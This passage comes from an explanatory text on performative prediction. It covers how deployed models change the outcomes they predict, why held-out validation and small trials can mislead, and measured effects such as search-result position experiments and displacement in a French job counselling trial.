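The same argument applies to the cancer centre that van Amsterdam and colleagues describe. Before the centre introduced its model, it gave radiotherapy to everyone, so its records contain no untreated patients. Imagine a second centre with identical records, where radiotherapy does nothing for patients with fast-growing tumours. If both centres stop treating these patients, 100 more in every 1,000 die within six months at the first centre, according to the invented figures used earlier. At the second, survival is unchanged and the patients avoid the side effects. A doctor could not tell which centre she works in by analysing the survival of treated patients.

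### How large is the error?

Validation is sometimes nearly right. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculate the error for a simple case, where the outcome is the sum of a direct effect of the person's features, α times the prediction, and random noise. They suppose that a developer fits the best possible model to records from the time of one deployed model, and that the institution is using a different one when it tests the result. With squared error, the expected loss rises by

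α² × d²

where d² is the average squared difference between the predictions of the two deployed models. Doubling the strength of the effect quadruples the extra loss, and so does doubling the distance between the models. An update that barely changes anyone's prediction will therefore perform about as well as its held-out score suggests.

When either bank moves from θ = 0 to θ = 0.2, every forecast changes by 0.2, so d² is 0.04. The effect has a strength of 0.25 in one direction or the other, so the formula gives an extra loss of 0.0025, because each bank's forecasts are now off by 0.05. The rest of the change in loss comes from repayment becoming easier to predict at the first bank and harder at the second. The formula omits this part because it assumes that predictions do not affect the noise.

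### The Lucas critique

Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected to the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The relations in these models came from the past behaviour of households and firms, who had acted partly on what they expected the government to do. A new policy would change those expectations, so the relations might change too. In the standard example, higher inflation occurs with lower unemployment in past data. If a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the association can disappear.

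In performative prediction, the deployed model takes the place of the policy in Lucas's argument. His argument depends on people forming expectations, but a prediction can change a person's outcome without their knowledge, for example, when doctors withhold a treatment because of a score the patient has never heard of.

Lucas's remedy was to build models on things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Strategic classification takes a similar approach, deriving people's responses from the cost of changing each feature. But those costs must be known, and the researchers in the Kenyan study needed an experiment to measure them.

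Causal inference has a notation for the missing information. E[Y | X = x, Ŷ = ŷ] is the average outcome among people with features x who received the prediction ŷ. E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)] is the average outcome if the institution gave the prediction ŷ to everyone with features x, whatever its model would have predicted. Deploying a new model is an intervention of this second kind. At the two banks, every past applicant received a forecast of 0.5, so the records contain no one with a forecast of 0.7, and the effect of giving that forecast is unknown.

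### Can causal methods recover the effect from old data?

Researchers often estimate the effects of interventions from ordinary records, without an experiment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang worked out when this is possible for the effects of predictions. Like Perdomo's result on calibration, their work assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not features, and that nobody's outcome depends on the predictions other people receive.

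One approach requires records of what the old model predicted for each person, as well as each person's features and outcome. A developer trains a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the old prediction. If this model captures the true effect of the prediction, the developer can feed it the predictions of any new candidate model to find the outcomes that would follow from deploying that candidate.

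The difficulty is that most models are deterministic, so people with the same features always get the same prediction. Suppose a bank has used θ = 0.2 for years. Everyone with a steady salary got a forecast of 0.7, and 75% of them repaid. Everyone else got 0.3, and 25% repaid. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly:

| Effect of the feature, μ | Effect of the forecast, ε | Loss if the bank deploys θ = 0.4 |
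|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The bank cannot choose between them, because everyone with a steady salary got the same forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove more generally that if predictions affect outcomes and the old model was deterministic, no one can identify the effect from the records without further assumptions.

They also show that ignoring this result can backfire. In a simulation, they took features from American census records and generated incomes that depended partly on a model's predictions. They then trained a second model to predict income from the features and the old model's predictions, using 200,000 cases. When the old model was deterministic and linear, the second model relied entirely on the old predictions, and it failed badly when they switched to a new model with very different predictions. A developer who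 had left out the old predictions would have done better.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions that remove the ambiguity. In their simulations, the second model was as accurate under each condition as one trained on data from the new deployment.

If a bank's old model sometimes gave different predictions by chance to people with the same features, the bank can compare what happened to them. This requires no assumption about the shape of the predictions' effect. The bank can then evaluate any new model that gives each kind of person a prediction the old model might also have given them. Some institutions already add random noise to predictions to protect privacy. Noise that can take any value lets the bank evaluate every possible new model, while noise that stays within limits lets it evaluate only models similar to the old one.

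Even a small amount of noise was enough in the simulations, but measuring the effect of small variations takes many cases. In the coin example, with ε = 0.25, forecasts of 0.65 and 0.75 for people with a steady salary would lead to repayment rates only 2.5 percentage points apart. The bank would need about 2,400 borrowers with each forecast for this difference to be twice its standard error. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9, the difference would be 10 points, and about 150 borrowers with each forecast would be enough. But the bank would then be setting interest rates partly at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is an obstacle to this.

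If a prediction affects people only through a yes-or-no decision, it is also enough for the decision to be partly random. Measurement error in the features can help too. Two equally able students may get different admission test scores, and so different predictions, because one had a bad day. A researcher who knows how much error the test contains can use this variation to estimate the predictions' effect.

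Many systems use cutoffs to sort people into a few categories, such as high risk and low risk. People just above and just below a cutoff are almost identical but get different predictions. If outcomes jump at the cutoff while everything else changes smoothly, the jump measures the effect of the prediction. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. On its own it gives the effect only for people near the cutoff. To extend the result to everyone, the developer has to assume that the prediction adds the same amount to everybody's outcome.

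The design also fails if people can choose their side of the cutoff. In Colombia, households clustered just below the threshold of the poverty score, so a researcher who compared the two sides would have been comparing manipulated scores with unmanipulated ones.

**Models more complex than the direct relation.** The third condition is that the old model contains patterns too complex to be part of the direct relation between features and outcome. It works even if past predictions were deterministic and continuous. Suppose a feature x directly affects the outcome along a straight line, and the old model's prediction was x². If the recorded outcomes follow 2x + 0.5x², the curved part must come from the prediction, so each unit of prediction adds 0.5 to the outcome. The developer can then use this effect to evaluate any new model.

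This condition is the easiest to meet but the hardest to trust, because a curved direct effect of x could produce the same records even if the predictions had no effect. Any conclusion about the predictions' effect therefore depends on the developer's belief that the direct relation is simple. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that large modern models are often more complex than what they describe, which is plausible but hard to verify for outcomes like default or graduation.

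Their results therefore partly support the objection. Causal methods can sometimes predict a new model's effects from old records, but they need either past predictions that varied in a useful way or an assumption from outside the records. An ordinary held-out score uses neither. An institution introducing its first model has no past predictions to study. Where a model was already in use, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that benchmark data sets rarely include the model's predictions, so this kind of analysis is impossible afterwards.

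In their simulations, the errors grew as the new model differed more from the old one, so they recommend the method for evaluating small updates rather than radically different models.

A developer can also specify the effect instead of estimating it. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) studies a learner who has only data from before deployment but knows what kind of shift the model will cause. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and a set of models is PAC-learnable if a learner with enough data will very probably find a model close to the best one in the set. The paper defines a performative empirical risk, which a developer can compute from the old data and the specified effect. In the coin example, the developer would subtract 2εθ² from each held-out loss. For effects that change the outcome probabilities linearly, the paper proves that any set of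 classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary setting remains learnable. The two banks therefore lack knowledge of ε, which they could not get from more records from before deployment.

### Old data already contain the effects of earlier decisions

The two banks started with unusually clean data, because a bank that uses a constant forecast treats everyone alike. Most records were collected when doctors, judges or an earlier model were already treating people differently.

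Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe an algorithm for predicting hospital readmission that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Their risk was lower because the hospital had been sending them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Held-out records from the same hospital would have confirmed the pattern, because the asthma patients in those records had received intensive care too. The predictions were accurate for patients treated in the old way, but they would have become dangerous if the hospital had used them to decide who could do without intensive care. Wang and colleagues expect the same difficulty in most important applications, because someone has usually already intervened in a problem serious enough to justify an algorithm.

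*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) illustrates its results with another example, the German public employment service. Caseworkers or models predict who is at high risk of long-term unemployment, and these predictions determine who gets a place on scarce training programmes. The later employment records therefore reflect both how employable people were and who got training. A new model fitted to these records would learn the risks people face under the old allocation of places, and deploying it would then change that allocation.

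The paper also distinguishes effects on the population from effects on the sample. A company that runs a route planner learns from the journeys of its own users, the people its predictions influence most. After several rounds of retraining, their journeys may no longer resemble those of other drivers, even if the sample was initially representative.

### What data from after deployment can show

Once a bank has deployed a model and borrowers have reacted, it can measure that model's performative risk directly. It can also confirm that the model is stable, but not that it is optimal.

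Suppose retraining has brought a bank to θ = 0.267. It forecasts repayment rates of 76.7% and 23.3% for the two groups, and those are the rates it observes, so the model passes the test for stability. But the bank would observe the same rates in each of these cases:

| Effect of the feature, μ | Effect of the forecast, ε | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | θ = 0.4 |
| 0.267 | 0 | θ = 0.267 |
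| 0.333 | −0.25 | θ = 0.222 |

The bank may already have the best model, or it may need to make its forecasts more extreme or less extreme. More records from the same deployment would not help the bank find out which, for the same reason that more old records did not help before. The bank would have to deploy other models or learn in some other way how borrowers respond.

Researchers have very little of this information for real systems. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built a distribution map by deploying a series of models and recording the data that followed each one. They explain that such a map would cover only the models someone had tried, would be tied to one type of model, and could be very expensive or even unethical to collect. Most experiments in the field therefore add a simulated reaction to a fixed data set, so the researchers choose the reaction that a real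 institution would need to find out.

### Systems already in use

Wang and colleagues examined what this means for predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight in detail. The eight include COMPAS, which American courts use to assess defendants before trial; the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps officials decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment; and Upstart's lending model.

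One of the seven objections Wang and colleagues raise is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A decision can change the outcome. For example, a high predicted risk of reoffending can lead to a higher bail amount, which can make reoffending more likely. They report concrete evidence for this objection in three of the eight systems (COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and Facebook's system for predicting suicide risk) and partial or circumstantial evidence in the other five. But the objection also covers cases other than performativity, where the model finds the right people but the intervention can't help them, such as a pupil who is likely to leave school because the family is moving away. These counts therefore don't measure how many of the systems change the outcomes they predict.

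Another objection concerns the training data, which often have selective labels. Upstart has labels only for people who got loans, and the hiring company HireVue has them only for people whom employers hired. Wang and colleagues conclude that no one can accurately measure the performance of such models from the available data.

Epic, a large American health software company, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. A 2021 study measured 0.63, and the company later stopped selling the tool in its one-size-fits-all form. This case shows that a developer's figures can be a poor guide to performance in hospitals, but it is weak evidence of performativity, because the drop could have come either from doctors acting on the warnings and preventing some cases or from differences between hospitals.

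How much this matters depends on how often decisions affect the outcomes that institutions predict. Wang and colleagues discuss an argument by Kleinberg and colleagues that many policy problems are like deciding whether to take an umbrella. The decision doesn't affect the rain, so an accurate forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues reply that they came across no real case in which a decision-maker could find the best intervention without causal knowledge. Their eight systems are not a random sample, because they chose systems that have severe consequences and are widely used by institutions. But a wrong estimate would also do the most damage in those cases.

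Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, and that critics should not have to prove harm each time. The two banks support part of this conclusion. A developer who offers only a good held-out score has given no evidence that the model will work well once it changes people's outcomes. But the first bank's model did better in use than in validation, so a lack of evidence about a model's effects is not evidence that they are harmful.

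As one alternative, Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries, in which an institution draws at random from all applicants who meet a minimum standard. They recommend this because no one can predict applicants' success accurately enough to justify fine distinctions between them. A lottery would also supply the random variation that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues require, because the institution could compare similar applicants who won and lost.

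## Can a small trial stand in for full deployment?

An institution that can't learn a model's effects from old records can try the model on some people first. In a randomised trial, it chooses at random who gets the new predictions, then compares the two groups' outcomes. The trial provides outcomes for people who have received the new predictions, which pre-deployment validation lacks. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference between them too large to be chance must come from the predictions.

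This result carries over to full deployment only if nobody's outcome depends on the predictions that other people receive. Statisticians call such a dependence interference. Let Y(1, s) be the average outcome of people who get the new predictions when a share s of the population gets them, and let Y(0, s) be the average outcome of people who don't. The institution wants to know the effect of giving the predictions to everyone instead of no one:

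Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

A trial that gives them to a share s measures something else:

Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)

Without interference, s makes no difference and the two quantities are equal. With interference, they can even have opposite signs.

### Ten drivers and six hundred

Suppose an accident has blocked part of a highway, which now takes 30 minutes and carries 1,000 drivers. A side road takes 15 + n/20 minutes when n cars use it. It carries 100 cars, so it takes 20 minutes.

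A company tests a navigation app by sending 10 randomly chosen highway drivers to the side road, which then takes 20.5 minutes. Each saves 9.5 minutes compared with the drivers who stayed on the highway. The company then releases the app to everyone, and 600 drivers follow its advice. The side road now takes 50 minutes, 20 minutes longer than the highway.

| Drivers who follow the app | Minutes on the side road | Minutes saved by each follower | Minutes saved by all drivers together |
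|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.5 | 9.5 | 45 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 125 |
| 100 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 200 | 30 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 600 | 50 | −20 | −15,000 |

The trial correctly measured what each follower saves when 10 drivers follow the app. It couldn't measure how the saving shrinks as more drivers follow, because the number of followers never varied. Repeating the trial on a hundred similar days would only make the 9.5-minute estimate more precise.

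The trial also left out the 100 drivers already using the side road, who belonged to neither group and each lost half a minute. With 100 followers, these drivers lose as much time in total as the followers save, but a company that tracked only its own users would still see a saving of five minutes each.

An app that used live travel times would stop diverting drivers once about 200 had followed its advice. Both roads would then take 30 minutes, so nobody would gain, and the 100 regular users of the side road would each lose 10 minutes.

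In the example, the highway takes 30 minutes no matter how many drivers leave it. On a real highway, the remaining drivers would probably speed up. The comparison group would then benefit from the app too, so the trial could understate its benefit.

Simulations based on real cities show a similar reversal. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) combined GPS data and road networks from Florence, Milan and Rome with routes recommended by leading navigation services. When few drivers followed the recommendations, carbon dioxide emissions fell. As more drivers followed them, the reduction shrank, and beyond a threshold that varied by city and service, it could vanish or become an increase. At full adoption, drivers' routes were up to 14% less diverse than if everyone had ignored the recommendations. A trial below the threshold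 would have found a real reduction in emissions that wider adoption could erase.

An app may stop helping its users once quite a small share of people use it. In a simulation in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), the freeway and the surrounding roads took equally long once about 17% of drivers used a routing app. By then, the app had moved traffic onto roads with lights and stop signs that planners had never designed for that traffic.

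Other models differ on what happens next. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) found that widespread use of routing apps can make congestion swing between highways as drivers keep switching to the faster one. It proposes limiting how quickly drivers react, much as smaller steps stabilised retraining in the trip example. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) proved that traffic in its model settles. But depending on how many drivers use the app, it may settle in a state where the roads can't take all the traffic and a queue builds up at the origin.

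### Competition for jobs

Competition for a fixed number of places has the same effect as congestion. If a town has ten vacancies, helping one applicant may only change who gets hired. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) measured this effect in France with a trial that varied the share of people treated.

The French government was paying private agencies to give intensive counselling to young, educated job seekers. The researchers randomly chose whether to offer this counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the eligible job seekers in each of 235 areas, then randomly chose who in each area would get the offer. Everyone else could still use the standard counselling from the public employment agency. The 0% areas showed how job seekers fared when none of them had to compete with people in the programme.

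J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of policies against poverty, summarised the results in 2013. After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people without one in the same areas. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in areas without the programme. In the notation above, Y(1, s) − Y(0, s) was 2.5 points and Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0) was −2.1. Compared with no programme, an offer therefore raised the chance of a long-term job by only about 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

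In the most competitive job markets, people without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than people in areas without the programme. Only 35% of those with an offer enrolled, which also reduced the benefit. The rest faced stronger competition without getting any help. After twelve months, people with an offer were no more likely to have a long-term job than people without one in the same areas.

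Taken at face value, the eight-month figures could even mean fewer long-term jobs overall. If 500 of an area's 1,000 eligible job seekers got an offer, about two more of those 500 would have long-term jobs, but about ten fewer of the other 500 would. This calculation is rough because the estimates are averages over areas where different shares of job seekers got offers.

The trial may also have missed some of the displacement. In earlier slides, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) pointed out that eligible job seekers may compete with people outside the study, such as less educated young people. Jobs those people lost would not show up in either group's results. In a very large labour market, the losses might be spread so thinly that no trial could detect them.

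The programme tested counselling and did not use a predictive model. But employment services do use predictions to decide who gets this kind of help, and a trial of a model used this way would face the same problem, because the people the model selected might find work only by taking jobs that others would have had.

### Algorithms that learn from each other's data

Online companies compare recommendation algorithms with randomised trials called A/B tests, in which some users get recommendations from algorithm A and others from algorithm B. Both algorithms usually keep training on all users' clicks during the test, so each algorithm's performance depends partly on data that its competitor generated. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

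An invented example based on their model shows how large the error can be. Before learning from any users, algorithm A gets 10 clicks per 100 visits and algorithm B gets 11. But A shows people more new videos, so its data are more informative. Training either algorithm on data from all users would add 4 clicks per 100 visits if A had served those users, but only 1 if B had.

| | Clicks for A | Clicks for B | A's lead |
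|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm deployed to everyone | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| A/B test with shared data | 12.5 | 13.5 | −1 |
| A/B test with separate data | 12 | 11.5 | 0.5 |

In the test with shared data, half the users generate data under A and half under B. Training on these data adds 2.5 clicks to both algorithms, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of A's better data. Brennan and colleagues call the alternative, training each algorithm only on its own users' data, a data-diverted experiment. It restores the correct ranking here but still understates A's lead, because each algorithm learns from half as many users as it would after full deployment.

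A company can also divide the videos, so that each algorithm recommends only its own half. The two groups then have even less influence on each other, but each algorithm has fewer videos to choose from, which may hurt one more than the other. In a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, Brennan and colleagues found that ordinary A/B tests could overstate how often users accept an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. In the comparisons they show, separating the data and dividing the items each reduced the error.

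Brennan and colleagues also found signs of this bias in a real recommender system with millions of users. The company had boosted recently published content in some countries and left the algorithm unchanged in others. Among the countries without the boost, engagement with recent content was higher where people's tastes overlapped more with tastes in the countries that had it. A likely explanation is that the shared training data carried the effect across borders. But this is a correlation in a before-and-after comparison, and they say it is not rigorous evidence.

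An error in estimating the size of an effect matters less if the company still picks the better algorithm. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, worked out when shared data reverse the ranking. One of their examples is a website that recommends cleaning companies based on customers' ratings.

Suppose one cleaning company satisfies 80% of its customers and another satisfies 60%. A greedy algorithm tries each once, then always recommends the one with the higher average rating. If the better company's first customer is unhappy and the other's is happy, which happens 12% of the time, the greedy algorithm never recommends the better company again. A second algorithm works the same way, except that it chooses at random for 1% of customers. The random choices result in about one fewer satisfied customer per 1,000, but they let the algorithm correct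 early mistakes.

When the two algorithms share ratings in an A/B test, the greedy algorithm learns from the other's random choices without losing satisfied customers to them. In a long test, it satisfies about one more customer per 1,000 than the other algorithm. If the website then deployed it alone, it would satisfy at least 23 fewer per 1,000 on average than the other algorithm, because it would have a 12% chance of recommending the wrong company forever.

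Li and colleagues prove a more general version of this for several standard algorithms. When the greedy algorithm is deployed alone, its total expected loss grows in proportion to the number of customers. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its loss stays below a fixed limit. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm even though it is far worse. If the worse algorithm instead explores too much, the test ranks the two correctly, because that algorithm still incurs the losses from its own exploration when data are shared.

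### People who adapt only when a rule matters

A trial can mislead even when people don't compete and the algorithms don't share data. In the lending example, it was worth buying up to 50 points at $20 each to get a $1,000 loan. Suppose the bank tries a cutoff of 600 on 2% of applicants, chosen at random after they apply, and decides on everyone else by an interview that ignores the score. Extra points then have a 2% chance of affecting the decision, so it is worth spending at most $20 on them, enough to buy one point.

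If original scores are evenly spread from 550 to 800, about 0.5% of the people who pass the cutoff in the trial will default, compared with 20% after full deployment. The bank could restore the incentive for applicants to raise their scores by telling them in advance which rule applies to them, but they might still need years to learn how. The Kenyan study avoided both problems by paying participants and showing some of them the formula.

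Norms and institutions may change even more slowly. If every lender relied on the same score, companies might start selling advice on how to raise it, and legislators might restrict what it could include.

A short trial ends before changes such as a new law or a new industry occur. A longer trial may miss them too, because they would affect both groups. The trial measures only the difference between the groups, so a change that affected both equally would cancel out.

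### When the sample confirms what the population refutes

Many companies retrain a model on data from a trial's participants before releasing it more widely. *Performative Learning Theory* analyses how much worse such a model can perform in the population than in the sample. In the worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true, while people in the population make them false. For example, drivers in San Francisco might trust a new routing app and behave as it predicts, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite.

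In the coin example, retraining on a trial could make a bank's model worse for the whole population. Suppose borrowers in the trial respond like those of the first bank in the previous section, who fulfilled forecasts, and everyone else responds like those of the second, who negated them. The model fitted to the old records then has a loss of 0.19 in the trial and 0.23 in the population. If the bank retrains on the trial's borrowers until the model is stable, the loss falls to 0.179 in the trial but rises to 0.25 in the population, the same as for giving everybody a forecast of one half.

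The paper proves limits on this kind of error. The simplest covers a model that the institution has retrained on a reacting sample, when the wider population has not yet reacted. With a chosen level of confidence,

population risk − training risk ≤ L × [S(n) + K × (m/n)^(1/p) × Δ]

Training risk is the model's loss on the data it was last trained on. As before, L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance between two cases. The sampling term S(n) shrinks towards zero as n, the number of people in the sample, grows. The number m is the most people whose data change in response to the predictions in any one round, so m/n is the share who react. Δ is the largest possible distance between two cases. The exponent depends on p, which determines the measure of distance between distributions, and p = 1 gives the earth mover's distance.

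Finally, K depends on the number of retraining rounds. It levels off if people's data and the retrained models respond weakly to each other, and can grow exponentially if they respond strongly.

A larger sample reduces only the first term. The second stays the same if the same share of people reacts. An institution that changes more people's outcomes therefore gets a weaker guarantee about everyone else, which the paper describes as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

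If the population reacts too, the limit includes a term 2LR, where R bounds how far either group's data can move. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the sample moves towards the predictions and the population moves away from them.

The paper illustrates the first bound with records of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. A model used 28 features of each person to predict who would stay unemployed. Within 14 days, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 people, or 3% of the sample. With 95% confidence, the bound on the gap was about 0.3, of which 0.01 came from sampling and 0.29 from the people whose data had changed.

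These figures are in units of logistic loss, where a forecast of 50% for everyone scores about 0.69. A gap of 0.3 is large on this scale, since a clearly informative model with a training loss of 0.4 could turn out to be no better than that forecast in the population. The gap is very unlikely to be larger than the bound, but it could be smaller. The paper calls the calculation an illustration because the records don't include any predictions, so nobody can tell which of the 1,816 changes a prediction caused.

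A second calculation, using another 41,585 records, simulated a job centre that gives training to the people with the highest predicted risk. It assumed that everyone who got training found work. The guarantee became weaker as the share of people trained rose from 1% to 50%.

According to the theory, an institution that knows nothing about how people react gets the best guarantee from the original model, fitted before anyone reacted, and should use later rounds only to estimate how many people react. In the coin example, the original model also does better in the population than the retrained one.

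But the estimate assumes that people react as often in the population as in the sample. The lending trial violates this assumption, because applicants had little reason to react until the rule applied to everyone. The bound would then be too low, however large the trial.

### Trials designed to measure scale

An institution can give the new model to everyone in some regions and no one in others. Within a treated region, drivers crowd the same roads, job seekers compete for the same vacancies, and applicants have a full incentive to adapt. The comparison is accurate if few drivers or job seekers cross between regions. Shared training data can still carry effects between regions, as the recommender test suggests, unless each region's model learns only from its own data. This design also misses effects that occur only at national scale, such as a change in the law.

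Regional trials need many regions because people in the same region share a local economy, so their outcomes aren't independent. The French trial covered 235 areas and nearly 30,000 job seekers, but its estimate of the overall effect of an offer was still statistically indistinguishable from zero. Brennan and colleagues likewise got less precise estimates when they randomised groups of similar users instead of individuals.

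Another option is a switchback experiment, in which everyone gets the new model for one period and the old one for the next. This suits roads because a traffic jam clears within hours, so a company could compare days with the app to days without it. It would not have worked for the French programme, because a vacancy filled in one month is still filled in the next.

Online tests have similar carry-over effects. Li and colleagues give the example of a shopper who sees a product while one algorithm is running and buys it after the company has switched to the other. Training data can also carry over if each algorithm learns from data collected while the other was running. And people have little reason to adapt to a rule that will change back next week, so switchbacks measure strategic behaviour and slow changes in institutions poorly.

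Varying the treated share, as Crepon and colleagues did, shows how the effect changes with scale. On the side road, followers would save 9.5 minutes in a trial with 10 of them and 5 minutes in a trial with 100, and a straight line through these results correctly predicts that the saving falls to zero at 200. Real travel times often rise more steeply as a road approaches its capacity, so the company might still overestimate how many drivers it could send. Setting the share to 100% in some areas removes the need to extrapolate within an area, but it doesn't show what would happen if every area had the programme at once and employers across the country changed how they hire.

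Many companies already release new models in stages, giving them to more users each time. Li and colleagues propose using these stages to check the result of an A/B test. If average performance across all users falls as more of them get the algorithm that won the test, that algorithm is probably the worse one. In the cleaning example, the warning might come late. Satisfaction could rise at first, because fewer customers get random recommendations, and fall only once these become too rare to correct mistakes quickly.

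What the company measures at each stage also matters. On the side road, the total saving for all drivers starts to fall after 50 followers, but the followers themselves keep saving time until there are 200 of them. A company that measures only its users' savings would notice the problem much too late.

Each stage also takes place at a different time, so the effects of a recession between two stages could be mistaken for effects of scale. Keeping a randomly chosen group on the old model helps rule this out, although interference can affect that group as well. A staged release can run long enough for people and institutions to adapt, but once everyone has the new model, no comparison group remains.

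## How large are the effects that have been measured?

The best way to measure how people respond to predictions is a field experiment, in which researchers randomly change what real people see or receive. A natural experiment can also measure real reactions, as long as nothing else differs between the people it compares. It uses variation that the researchers did not create, such as a cutoff that puts nearly identical people into different categories. A simulation on real data is weaker evidence because it applies an assumed reaction to real records. It can show what would follow from that reaction, but not whether people would react that way.

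The Kenyan phone experiment and the Colombian natural experiment tested how people adapt to a rule. A field experiment on Google and Bing and a natural experiment in Wisconsin's schools tested whether acting on a prediction changes the outcome. Simulations of drug policing in Oakland, California, examined how predictions can distort the records.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can move people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. An investigator first chooses a population, a set of changes the firm could make, and a way to measure the distance between two versions of a person's data. For each possible change f, she works out how far it would move each person's data and takes the average. The firm's performative power, P, is the largest of these averages:

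P = max over f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is person u's data under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what the data would be under f.

Suppose a video platform could either make every viewer watch four more minutes of political videos a week, or make half the viewers watch ten more minutes and the other half ten fewer. The second change leaves average viewing time the same, but the platform's power is ten minutes because the formula averages the size of each person's change. Power also depends on which outcome is measured, so the same platform might have a lot of power over what viewers watch and little over what creators make.

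Performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a firm fits the best model to its existing data, its performative risk is at most 4LP above that of the optimal model. Here P is the firm's performative power and L, as in the earlier bounds, limits how fast the loss can change. A firm with no performative power therefore can't do better than ordinary supervised learning.

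The bound is loose when power is large. In the coin example, L is 2, and a bank that now gives everyone the same forecast can shift repayment probabilities by up to 0.25. The bound then allows a gain of up to 2, but deploying θ = 0.4 instead of θ = 0.2 gains 0.02.

Hardt and colleagues also show that a monopoly has the most power in a model of strategic classification. In the earlier lending example, a bank without competitors could make applicants buy up to 50 points for a loan worth $1,000 to them. If applicants could get a loan worth $600 to them elsewhere, they would spend at most $400, enough for 20 points. Two banks that offered identical loans would have no power in this model, because applicants would leave whichever bank demanded more.

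### Rearranging search results

P is the largest effect of any change the firm could make, so the effect of any single change is a lower bound on P. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used this in *An engine not a camera* to study search engines without access to their algorithms. They built a browser extension that rearranged the search results on participants' own computers.

Each time a participant searched on Google, the extension hid the page, chose an arrangement at random, and displayed the page that way. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for people to notice. The extension left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three ordinary results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. One arrangement combined hiding and swapping. On Bing, the only change it made was to swap the top two results. It never added anything, and it kept the same arrangement if someone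 repeated a search.

The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants. The researchers recorded 56,971 clicks and analysed 45,625 of them. They left out clicks from each participant's first four days, when knowing about the study might have changed their behaviour, and from pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results. Google accounted for 98.9% of the clicks.

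| Searches | Change to the page | Result affected | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Google searches | Swap first and second results | First | 44% |
| All Google searches | Swap first and third results | First | 63% |
| All Google searches | Swap second and third results | Second | 39% |
| All Bing searches | Swap first and second results | First | 53% |
| Google searches with a shopping box | Add the box | First | 23% |
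| Google searches with a shopping box | Add the box and ads | First | 44% |
| Google searches with a shopping box | Add the box and swap first and second results | First | 53% |
| Google searches with a shopping box | Add the box and ads and swap first and second results | First | 66% |

Moving Google's top result down one place in random swaps cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Unlike ordinary click records, the swaps separate the effect of position from people's preferences, because they change only the result's position.

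Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, the data would therefore support almost any of these arrangements, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them as close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered. Google's original first result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension put it there.

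The figures for shopping boxes are less certain. The researchers measured the effect of adding a box by comparing pages where the extension hid it with pages where it did not. Only 3.2% of the clicks, roughly 1,500, came from searches with such a box, and they were split among the different arrangements. The Bing figure is based on only about 500 clicks.

The participants were volunteers whom the researchers had contacted personally or by email, and they knew the study's purpose. But *An engine not a camera* notes that the European Commission, in its case against Google, reported a similar effect in Britain when a result moved down two places. The large effect of position therefore does not seem limited to these 85 people.

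The experiment measures the effect of changing one results page at a time. To extend the result to all searches, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that a rearranged page doesn't affect the person's later searches. This is reasonable for small, occasional swaps, but would be less so if a search engine permanently ranked its results badly, because users might learn to scroll down or go elsewhere. An earlier experiment on Bing, which formed part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

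### The Google Shopping case

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. Google had moved rival services down its search results, often by several places, and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's General Court dismissed Google's challenge in 2021, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024.

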